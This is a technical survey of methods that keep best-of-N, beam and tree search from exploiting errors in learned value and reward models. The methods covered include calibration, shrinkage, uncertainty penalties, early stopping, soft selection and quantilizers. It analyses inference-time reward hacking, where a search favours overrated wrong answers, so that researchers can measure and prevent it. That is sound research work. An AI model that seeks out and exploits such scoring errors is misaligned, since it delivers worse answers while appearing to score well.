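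*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido et al., 2026) describes a biomedical search system that used to take its negatives only from BM25 and now also takes them from an embedding retriever. One of its sampling schemes starts with the full list and gradually narrows to the ten hardest negatives. This could suit a reranker that will score a short list, but it seems risky for a long one because the last stage of training leaves out deep documents and concentrates on the ranks where unlabelled relevant documents are most likely. A developer can keep some deep and random documents in the data throughout training and adjust their share by comparing breadth curves.

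### What retraining cannot fix

A training round can miss rare errors. A round with 1,000 problems and 256 candidates each produces 256,000 candidates, so an error that occurs in one in a million candidates has about a 23 percent chance of appearing. To find it with 95 percent probability, the developer needs about 3 million candidates. In best-of-256, however, such an error can determine at most about 0.026 percent of the choices. Missing it matters mainly if a single bad choice is very harmful or if the search will later become much wider.

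The training data also goes out of date when the generator changes. In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator partly on solutions found by search, while keeping the value model that guided the search frozen. They note that the value model's scores can become stale as the generator improves. In their analysis, if every score is within ε of the true chance of success, a search that makes K choices lowers the chance of a correct answer by at most 2Kε compared with the generator alone. With ten choices and errors of up to 0.02, that allows a loss of 40 percentage points, so a small drift in the scores can make the guarantee nearly useless.

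Near the end of training, the value model ranked candidates only weakly on 35 problems, with a rank correlation of 0.24 for the smaller generator (interval 0.04 to 0.43) and 0.15 for the larger one (−0.08 to 0.37). For the larger generator, choosing the top-scored candidate brought no measurable gain. Staleness could explain this, but the value model may have ranked these candidates just as weakly at the start. Search was still useful over the whole run. The larger generator averaged 40.0 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 36.8 percent after training without search, though each figure comes from a single training run.

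Liu and colleagues suggest tracking ranking quality and retraining the value model when that quality stops improving. With only 35 problems, the intervals are too wide to detect a modest decline, so a developer who relies on this check will need a larger set of problems.

Each retraining can also create new errors. The retrained value model may score the old winners correctly, but the next search will select whichever candidates the new model overrates. Testing on candidates from earlier rounds will therefore overstate how well the search performs. After every round, the developer should run the search with the new value model on fresh problems and recompute the breadth curve.

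DAgger returns the policy that did best on validation data, which may not be the last one trained. It makes sense to choose among versions of a value model the same way. The chosen version then needs a final test on problems that weren't used to choose it, just as a chosen breadth limit does. If the search no longer reaches unfamiliar candidates but the model still overrates the ones the search selects, the selection effect is the likely cause, and further rounds of training may help little.

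## Correcting the scores for uncertainty

Even after retraining at the deployed breadth, a value model will score some candidates less accurately than others. A developer can adjust the scores before the search compares them, without changing the model. In best-of-N, the best-known adjustments cannot improve the choice because they do not change which candidate comes first.

### What calibration can change

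A value model is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 80 percent of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Developers use three standard methods to improve calibration after training, and fit each of them on labelled candidates. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output z, the number it converts into a probability, by a constant T:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

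Platt scaling replaces z/T with az + b, which can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression instead sorts the candidates by score and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches their correctness.

As long as T and a are positive, the first two methods keep the candidates in the same order. For example, two solutions with raw outputs of 3 and 2 have scores of 0.95 and 0.88. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.82 and 0.73, but the first solution still ranks higher. Best-of-N therefore returns the same solution as before at every N, so its breadth curve doesn't change.

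Isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties. Suppose solutions that score between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 70 percent of the time, but those above 0.9 only 50 percent of the time. The fitted function can't fall as the original score rises, so if the two groups are equally large, it gives both a score of 0.6. With random tie-breaking, the overrated group no longer always ranks first, which helps a little, but isotonic regression can't rank the better group above it.

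Calibration can change the result when a search adds scores together. In a weighted vote, one solution with the answer 12 might score 0.95, while two solutions with the answer 14 score 0.45 each, so 12 wins by 0.95 to 0.90. After temperature scaling with T = 2, the totals are 0.81 for 12 and 0.95 for 14, so 14 wins.

Calibrated scores are mainly useful for decisions that compare a score with something outside the current problem. A system might send an answer to a person if its score is below 0.7, give more samples to whichever of two problems has the lower-scoring best answer, or stop sampling once a score passes 0.9. For these decisions, the developer should fit the calibration on the winners of searches at the deployed breadth, because a winner can be less likely to be correct than a random solution with the same score. The best of 256 solutions to an easy problem may score 0.99, so a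 winner that scores only 0.9 probably comes from a hard problem.

### Shrinking each score by its own error

A correction can change the order if it treats accurate and inaccurate scores differently. Suppose the true quality of the candidates for a problem varies around a mean m with variance τ², and the error in candidate i's score has variance σᵢ². If both are Gaussian and the error is independent of quality, the best estimate of the candidate's true quality is

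$$\hat q_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(s_i - m).$$

The formula moves every score towards the prior mean, and moves the least accurate scores furthest. The table shows the result for two candidates, with a prior mean of 0.4 and a prior variance of 0.02.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Weight on the score | 0.89 | 0.33 |
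| Corrected value | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Candidate B led by 0.15 before the correction and trails by 0.06 after it. It would have needed a score above 0.93 to win.

Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian corrections of this kind for the optimizer's curse. If the assumptions hold, the winner's corrected value is right on average, however many candidates the search compares. The correction also helps in the earlier example, where one familiar candidate was worth 0.6, 64 unfamiliar ones were worth 0.4 each, and the uncorrected search almost always picked an unfamiliar one. With the same prior as in the table, an unfamiliar candidate has to score above 1.0 to win, and the chance that any of the 64 does so is about 8 percent. With 1,000 unfamiliar candidates, the chance is 74 percent. The prior is too generous here because it allows for some unfamiliar candidates being good, when all of them are equally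 poor.

Shrinkage can also raise a score. With an error of 0.2, a score of 0.20 rises to 0.33. That candidate then ranks above one that scored 0.25 with an error of 0.05, which ends up at 0.27. This is reasonable if 0.4 really is the average for the problem, but harmful if the developer took the average from somewhere else. In the Breakout frame where the agent was about to lose the ball, the unfamiliar states' scores were apparently too close to the average for the whole game, so shrinking them further towards it would have made the mistake worse. The prior mean should therefore describe candidates for the same problem, and if possible of the same kind. For example, a reranker's documents from around rank 3,000 need a lower prior mean than those from the top 100.

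The correction depends even more on the error sizes. Candidate B loses when the standard deviation of its error is 0.20, but would win if it were below about 0.14. When the candidates fall into visible groups, such as ranges of retrieval rank, the developer can estimate each group's error from a labelled pool. Solutions from one generator have no such groups, so the developer needs an error estimate for each solution.

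### Ensembles and the errors they share

An older way to get this estimate is to train several value models, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their scores differ. The search can then rank candidates by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites several ensemble methods from 2023 and 2024 for reward models. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of a reward model's errors but don't eliminate it.

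Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation was that the members of an ensemble make similar errors. Suppose each of k models has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score's error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error only to 0.77σ, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.71σ. The expected inflation of the best of 64 equally good candidates falls from 2.34σ to 1.81σ with five models. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 1.05σ.

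Disagreement among the models reveals only the part of the error that they don't share. If all five learned that long answers tend to be good, they may all give a long wrong answer a score between 0.88 and 0.92. The lowest score is then nearly as inflated as the highest, and the small spread makes the score look reliable.

Another obstacle is that training a reward model can take about as much computation as training the language model it is based on. Yu, Wu and Block note that organisations typically train only one reward model for each domain.

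### Keeping uncertain candidates in a beam search

Yu and colleagues reduced the computation required by duplicating only the last layer of the value model. They had also found that ordinary beam search falls behind repeated sampling as the number of returned solutions grows. Their 2025 follow-up addresses this weakness with a new value model that gives each partial solution a range of plausible scores, which the search uses to decide which partial solutions to keep.

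The body of the network converts a partial solution into a list of numerical features. An ordinary value model has a single final layer that turns those features into one score. The new model has an ensemble of final layers, and the program draws a score by combining their outputs with random weights. The more the layers' outputs differ for a solution, the more the score varies between draws. Extra draws add little computation because the body, which accounts for most of it, runs only once per partial solution.

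The search then has to choose which partial solutions to keep. Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among uncertain options, draws one plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an option is therefore about the chance that the option is the best. Group Thompson Sampling extends this to beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step.

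The earlier candidates A and B show how Thompson sampling differs from ranking by corrected value. After shrinkage, A's value is 0.58 with a remaining standard deviation of 0.05, and B's is 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Ranking always puts A first, but Thompson sampling would put B first about 31 percent of the time, which is the probability that B is truly better.

On GSM8K, coverage with this method was 67.8 percent for one returned solution, 87.5 percent for 8 and 90.5 percent for 16. Ordinary beam search had higher coverage with one solution but lower coverage with 8 and 16. With 16, the new method only matched repeated sampling. The correction therefore recovered the coverage lost to the search but did not make search better than repeated sampling, which also generates much less text. A later revision of the paper also tests harder problem sets and again reports better coverage.

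Some of the improvement may come from the randomness itself, since any random selection rule tends to keep a more varied set of solutions. To find out whether the uncertainty estimates help, a developer should compare the method with a random draw that favours high scores from an ordinary value model.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block's method, called caution, instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. It works with best-of-N and an existing reward model, and uses the reward model's internal processing of an answer to estimate how unfamiliar the answer is.

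First, the developer has the generator write answers to a set of training questions. These answers need no labels. The developer runs the frozen reward model on each answer and records the features from one of the model's layers, then trains a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those features from the same question and answer. The predictor becomes accurate for the kinds of answers the generator usually writes and stays less accurate for unusual ones.

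At deployment, the search computes the squared distance between the predicted features P and the actual features T, and subtracts it from the reward model's score:

$$s_{\text{cautious}} = s - \lambda\,\lVert P - T\rVert^2.$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation is of the same order as running the reward model itself.

The researchers had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 answers per question and scored them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best N and at N = 512.

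| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy at large N. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although Yu, Wu and Block describe the improvement with N as steady. Their headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative and compares the best result with the penalty to the reward model's result at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, which is still large.

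More surprisingly, the last row shows that selecting the answer with the smallest penalty, and ignoring the reward model entirely, was nearly as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. A developer who tries this method should also test the penalty by itself, because a gain from adding the penalty doesn't show that the value model still helps.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer about a pet shop rose from 976th to first. Only the short answer gave its result in the format the prompt asked for, and the researchers suspect that this difference made the long one look unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting instead of better reasoning. The very low accuracies on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard are also consistent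 with many answers failing on format, though the results don't establish this.

Accuracy on GSM8K depended on which features the predictor had to reproduce and on the predictor's size. At N = 512, accuracy reached 81.0 percent when the predictor reproduced the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9 percent at any penalty strength when it reproduced those of a randomly initialised network. A larger predictor with the same structure as the reward model reproduced the features about twice as accurately but selected worse, with 78.4 to 80.2 percent correct compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the small versions. Apparently it could also reproduce the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones.

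Yu, Wu and Block also prove, for a simplified case, that the penalised choice gets relatively close to the best available answer as N grows. The proof assumes that the value model is exactly right about the features that determine quality and wrong only in directions unrelated to quality. The penalty doesn't lower the scores of bad answers that the reward model overrates if the generator often writes answers of that kind, because the predictor learns to treat them as familiar. It also lowers the scores of excellent answers that are unusual.

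### When to keep an uncertain candidate and when to avoid it

Group Thompson Sampling gives uncertain candidates a chance of being selected, while caution lowers their scores. They differ because Group Thompson Sampling is used to keep several partial solutions so that at least one leads to a correct answer, and caution is used to choose one complete answer.

If the search keeps only candidate A, the expected quality is 0.58. If it keeps both A and B, and later steps reveal which is better, the expected quality of the better one is 0.60. Most of this gain comes from B's uncertainty. If B's value of 0.52 were known as precisely as A's, keeping B would add less than 0.01. When a system has to commit to one candidate immediately, no later step can reveal that B is poor, and choosing B instead of A lowers the expected quality by 0.06.

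The GSM8K results fit this account. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, giving uncertain candidates a chance of being selected lowered coverage by 7.6 points compared with ordinary beam search when the beam had a single place, but raised it by 4.7 points when the search returned 16 solutions.

A system can also combine the two approaches by using Thompson sampling to decide which partial solutions to continue, then applying a penalty when it picks the final answer. The penalty is unnecessary if a reliable external check determines the final choice.

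Shrinkage is often enough for that final choice. If the error estimates are right and the goal is to get as many correct answers as possible, the best choice is the candidate with the highest corrected value, and a further penalty for uncertainty can only lower the average number of correct answers. An extra penalty makes sense when the harm from a bad answer outweighs the benefit of a good one, as with a robot near a person's hand, or when the developer suspects that the error estimates are too small. The Bellman-error penalty for Atari agents is a related correction, since the agent must commit to one action at every step.

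### When the uncertainty estimate fails too

All these corrections rely on a learned or measured estimate of uncertainty, and that estimate may be wrong for unfamiliar candidates. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports an example of this. The researchers trained a second model to predict when a process reward model's scores would be unreliable. The search then generated more continuations wherever the predicted uncertainty was high, to try to resolve it.

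The uncertainty model did well on held-out examples that resembled its training data, but using it didn't improve the search. With instruction-tuned language models, the method only matched ordinary beam search. With reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it consistently made results worse as the search budget grew. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty model failed on the unusual states reached by the search, just as the process reward model did.

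A similar method has had better results. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) tested 15 combinations of generator and reward model at budgets from 4 to 256. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one version of the method averaged 15.9 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for the strongest method without uncertainty estimates. On MATH-500, the same version averaged 70.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent, and a version that also learned how to distribute the budget reached 73.7 percent. Uncertainty estimates can therefore help in a search, but averages over all budgets can hide a decline at the largest ones, where the other study found the harm.

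Selection also weakens the correction, because a search that ranks candidates by score minus penalty favours those with an inflated score and too small a penalty. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is badly overrated and the uncertainty estimate catches 95 percent of these. The overrated solutions it misses then occur once in 20,000, so the search can be about 20 times as wide with the same chance of meeting one. A wide enough search will still find one.

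Before relying on an uncertainty estimate, a developer should test it on candidates that the search reaches at its deployed breadth. The developer can, for example, group labelled candidates by predicted error and measure the actual error in each group. In the shrinkage example, A won because its predicted error was only 0.05. If the measured error in A's group is 0.20, A's corrected value falls from 0.58 to 0.47, and B should have won.

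## Limiting how strongly the search selects

A developer who can't make the scores reliable can make the search depend on them less. The measures for doing this differ mainly in what the developer must supply. Setting a fixed limit on N requires labelled candidates, and in the held-out tests on real reward models the limit helped only in the few cases where the top-scored candidates were poor. Other measures require only the scores, a setting for how far to trust the value model, or a source of candidates that is acceptable without selection.

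### Stopping early from the scores alone

Yano and colleagues propose tail-tension early stopping, a rule for tasks with right and wrong answers that uses unlabelled scores to predict when more candidates will do harm. In their analysis, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored incorrect one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large N, the selected answer usually comes from the group with more extreme high scores. Each of these two comparisons can favour correct or incorrect answers, which gives four phases.

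| Correct answers win most pairs | Group with more extreme high scores | Typical accuracy as N grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Correct | Rises throughout |
| No | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| No | Incorrect | Falls throughout |

If both groups have Gaussian scores, the group with the higher mean wins most pairs and the group with the larger standard deviation has the more extreme scores. The highest correct score is then roughly $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}$ and the highest incorrect score $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$. When incorrect answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, the two are equal at

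$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Dalal and colleagues' limit for beam search has a similar form, but with the noise itself in the denominator. It also doesn't account for the increase in the number of correct answers as N grows.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. On MATH problems, a reward model called RAMO gave correct solutions a mean score of −5.4 (standard deviation 1.92) and incorrect ones a mean of −7.3 (standard deviation 2.63). The crossover calculated from these figures is near 40 candidates, but rounding in the figures alone could shift it anywhere from about 20 to 75.

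The rule applies the formula separately to each problem while the search runs. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores so far and assumes that the Gaussian with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other Gaussian has the larger spread, the rule calculates $n^*$. Once the number of candidates has reached both 32 and $n^*$, the search stops and returns the candidate with the highest score.

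Yano and colleagues tested the rule on 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a budget of 8,192 candidates, first for all problems and then for those where a wide search did harm.

| Reward model | All, no stopping | All, with the rule | Harmed, no stopping | Harmed, with the rule | Computation saved |
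| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

The rule mainly saves computation. On the harmed problems, accuracy with 32 candidates had been between 16 and 25 percent, and the rule prevented only 29 to 44 percent of the loss from that level. At an average of 1,024 candidates, it reached 33.9 percent, while none of five versions of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci and colleagues exceeded 32.2 percent.

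Yano and colleagues limit the method to verifiable answers whose scores form two roughly Gaussian groups, with the correct group higher on average. In 11 percent of cases the incorrect answers had the higher mean, so the rule swapped the two groups. In most of these cases the incorrect answers also had the larger spread, so more search steadily lowers accuracy and the rule never stops it. In the rest, which make up 1.4 percent of all cases, the correct answers had the larger spread, and the rule could stop a search that would later have recovered. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1.0 reduces that 1.4 percent to 0.4 percent, but it also reduces the share of cases the rule treats as candidates for useful stopping from 71 to 57 percent.

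The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the scores of incorrect MATH solutions passed a test for a Gaussian distribution on only 9 percent of problems. Although 71 percent of cases met the conditions for an eventual decline in accuracy, accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 candidates. Either the crossover often lies beyond that number, or the fitted curves describe the highest scores poorly.

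### Choosing at random in favour of high scores

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates as usual, but then picks one at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to be picked. The probability of picking candidate i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j/T}}.$$

The temperature T controls how much the scores affect the choice. Near zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at a very high temperature it ignores the scores. The table shows three candidates at two temperatures, with two possible sets of true qualities. In the first set, the value model overrates A, and the true qualities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. In the second, the model ranks the candidates correctly, and their true qualities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

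| | Best-of-N | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of A (score 0.9) | 100% | 72% | 44% |
| Chance of B (score 0.8) | 0% | 27% | 36% |
| Chance of C (score 0.5) | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| Expected quality if A is overrated | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Expected quality if the ranking is right | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The last two rows show why T needs tuning. The higher temperature gains 0.16 if the value model is wrong about A and loses 0.19 if it is right.

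Unlike best-of-N, the soft version depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. The search also still picks a candidate with a very high score almost every time. If A scored 5 instead of 0.9, the search would pick it more than 99.9 percent of the time even at T = 0.5. Replacing each score with its percentile among the generator's outputs removes this weakness.

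*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, an alternative with one setting instead of two. It chooses the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, then returns the candidate with the highest score. On average it draws as many candidates as best-of-N with N = μ + 1.

Because Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, the KL divergence of its output distribution from the generator is never more than 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score percentile. This does not prevent the failure, since true quality in the experiments also rose and then fell as μ grew.

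HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses the setting for any of these methods. It needs candidates that have both a score and a true-quality label, and the label can come from a stronger but slower judge. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which a small change does not alter the expected true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the temperature at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs the search returns. If higher-ranked outputs are still better on average, the search should weight the scores more heavily.

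HedgeTune looks for a single turning point in the breadth curve. The curve can have more than one, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of quality. Their claim needs a condition on how quality varies with rank, which Gui and colleagues supply. For example, if the candidates between the 50th and 99th percentiles and those in the top 0.01 percent are all correct, and the rest are all wrong, best-of-N is right 49 percent of the time with one candidate, 92 percent with 5, 6 percent with 500 and 99 percent with 50,000. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve before relying on HedgeTune's answer.

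In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made quality fall as scores rose within the top 5 percent of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When quality declined at large N, tuning any of the three methods prevented the decline. When the small model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore its scores. This test used the larger reward model to measure true quality, so it doesn't show how well tuning works when humans judge the responses.

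### A guarantee based on the average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a method whose worst case does not deteriorate as N grows. InferenceTimePessimism separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection, which it controls with a constant β. It first draws N candidates and finds a threshold t such that the weights

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_i - t}{\beta}\right)$$

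average 1. It then goes through the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra random draw.

For the three scores above and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.55. A's weight is 1.75, B's is 1.25 and C's is zero, so the method picks A about 58 percent of the time and B 42 percent. These weights grow linearly with the score, whereas those in soft best-of-N grow exponentially, so a very high score gives much less advantage here.

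The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, ε, is the value model's typical error on the generator's own outputs, measured as the root of the mean squared error. The second measures how much a better way of answering differs from the generator:

$$C = E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator writes answer y, and π*(y) is the probability of y under the better way of answering. Huang and colleagues call C coverage, but it isn't the share of problems with a correct candidate. Suppose the generator is right 20 percent of the time, and the better way produces only the generator's correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is then five times as likely, so C is 5.

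The average error under the better way of answering is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is about 0.11 for C = 5 and ε = 0.05. With the best β and enough candidates, InferenceTimePessimism falls short of the better way by at most a constant times this bound. Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee even at its best N, because its worst-case shortfall shrinks only by a factor of about 100 when ε shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

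For a fixed β, adding candidates can lower the expected quality to the guaranteed level but never below it. The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know, so β still needs tuning. The number of candidates required grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. Because ε is an average over the generator's own outputs, the guarantee doesn't cover a beam search that reaches other kinds of candidates.

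The experiments compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β and the same maximum budget, using Phi-3-Mini, a small model, as the generator. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the generator alone.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
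| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Across three test sets, InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The only clear difference is for OASST, where best-of-N did harm. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N is at less of a disadvantage when answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference on tasks such as grading whole proofs. Best-of-N also could not use a smaller N in this comparison.

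Yu and colleagues, who developed the caution penalty for unfamiliar answers, consider the method too conservative. It limits every departure from the generator's usual outputs, including those towards better answers.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that a search should select more strongly for high scores when extreme scores are rare, because an outlier is then likely to be good, and less strongly when they are common. Their method estimates how heavy the upper tail is with the Hill estimator, which averages how far the top few scores exceed a cut-off on a logarithmic scale. It then sets the strength of selection accordingly through Tsallis divergence, a family of distance measures that includes the ones used in soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism.

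Hsu and colleagues report that their method outperforms fixed strategies in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests. The tail estimate needs no labels, but it is imprecise. If it uses the top six of 64 scores, its standard error is about 40 percent of its value. You also can't tell from unlabelled scores whether correct or incorrect answers are causing a heavy tail. Yano and colleagues point out that if correct answers are causing it, best-of-N can keep improving, so limiting selection would be a mistake.

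### Quantilizers and trusted distributions

Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to limit harm without estimating the value model's errors. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of candidates that the developer trusts, such as the outputs of a tested generator. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

With q = 0.1 and 1,000 candidates drawn from the trusted distribution, a quantilizer picks at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Each candidate has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the pick were made from all the candidates, so no output can become more than ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q = 10 times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if one in 10,000 outputs is dangerously flawed, the quantilizer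 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a flawed output, even if the value model gives all of them the highest score. Best-of-1,000 could return a flawed output 9.5 percent of the time.

Best-of-10 satisfies the same bound, since it can't make an output more than ten times as likely either. The quantilizer has a higher average score percentile, 95 compared with 91, but it needs many more candidates, so best-of-N with a small N takes less compute for a developer who only wants the bound.

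The guarantee is too weak to be useful if the trusted distribution isn't safe enough. If 5 percent of the generator's outputs are harmful, the bound on the chance of choosing a harmful one is 50 percent for q = 0.1. The bound also applies only to a single choice, so a search that selects again at each of five steps could make an output 100,000 times as likely. A generator tested on one kind of task may behave differently on another, and then its distribution can no longer be trusted. The bound also doesn't ensure that the chosen output is good.

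### Giving the score less to decide

Some searches can use more than the highest score to choose an answer. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer, so over many solutions an answer's total is proportional to its frequency times its average score. If the correct answer appears 30 percent of the time with an average score of 0.6, and the most common wrong answer appears 40 percent of the time with an average of 0.4, the correct answer wins by 0.18 to 0.16. A flawed solution that appears on average once in 1,000 draws and scores 1 adds only 0.001 to its answer's total, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions would select it about 63 percent of the time.

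More samples make the result of the vote more certain, whether it is right or wrong. Yano and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2024) that the error of majority voting falls roughly exponentially with N when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if the wrong answer in the example had an average score of 0.5, it would win, and more reliably as N grew. Voting also misses correct answers that the generator rarely finds, and it can't be used for essays or other outputs that have no shared final answer.

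A beam search can keep some candidates that the value model did not choose. Suppose it keeps eight of 64 candidates, with six chosen by the value model and two chosen at random from the other 58. If five of those 58 could still lead to the right answer, using a quarter of the eight places for random candidates keeps at least one of the five only about 17 percent of the time.

A developer may do better to reserve part of the budget for complete solutions that the generator writes without any selection. The final set then has at least the coverage of those independent solutions, however badly the value model guides the rest of the search. In Yu, Li and Wang's GSM8K results, eight independent solutions had nearly as much coverage as a beam search that returned 16. A developer should still compare the mixture with search alone and independent sampling alone, because the final selector may pick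 worse answers from a more varied set.

Narrowing what the generator proposes is more useful against input shift. The generator can sample at a lower temperature or exclude very improbable words. Cohen and Beck used such an exclusion to stop translations from getting worse in wide beams. A tree search can expand only the actions that the policy rates most probable. With 18 actions and a depth of 3, trying the three most probable at each step reduces the tree from 5,832 leaves to 27. For a reranker, the equivalent is a shorter retrieved list. These limits also remove some good candidates, and they don't help if the value model scores a common kind of candidate too highly.

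### What a limit costs and what to try first

Every measure here gives up some of the gain from search where the value model is reliable. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, limiting the search to 32 candidates instead of 8,192 would have reduced accuracy over all problems from 39.5 to 33.5 percent, though it would have kept accuracy on the harmed problems at 15.7 percent instead of letting it fall to 4.9 percent. Softer selection can lose gains in the same way, though it helped the simulated robot arm with two of its three faulty verifiers.

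Real declines have been rare in best-of-N tests, so a developer should have some evidence of one before accepting this drawback. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Situation | First measure to try | Sign that it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The breadth curve still rises at the planned breadth | No limit | A later curve, after a change of generator or input format, turns down |
| Labels show a decline in best-of-N | A fixed limit on N | No clear gain on problems not used to choose it |
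| Labels show a decline, but coverage at the best N is low | Soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature | The best temperature ignores the scores, or does no better than a smaller N |
| No large labelled pool, and answers are right or wrong | Tail-tension stopping with a minimum gap between means | In a small labelled sample, wrong answers score higher on average |
| Solutions share short final answers | Weighted voting | Accuracy falls as N grows because a common wrong answer wins |
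| Rare outputs could do serious harm | A small N, or a quantilizer | The generator's own rate of harm, multiplied by N or 1/q, is too high |
| Beam search discards correct paths | Independent solutions alongside the beam | Coverage rises but final answers don't improve |
| Tree search or reranking reaches unfamiliar candidates | Fewer actions or a shorter list | Coverage falls and true quality doesn't rise |
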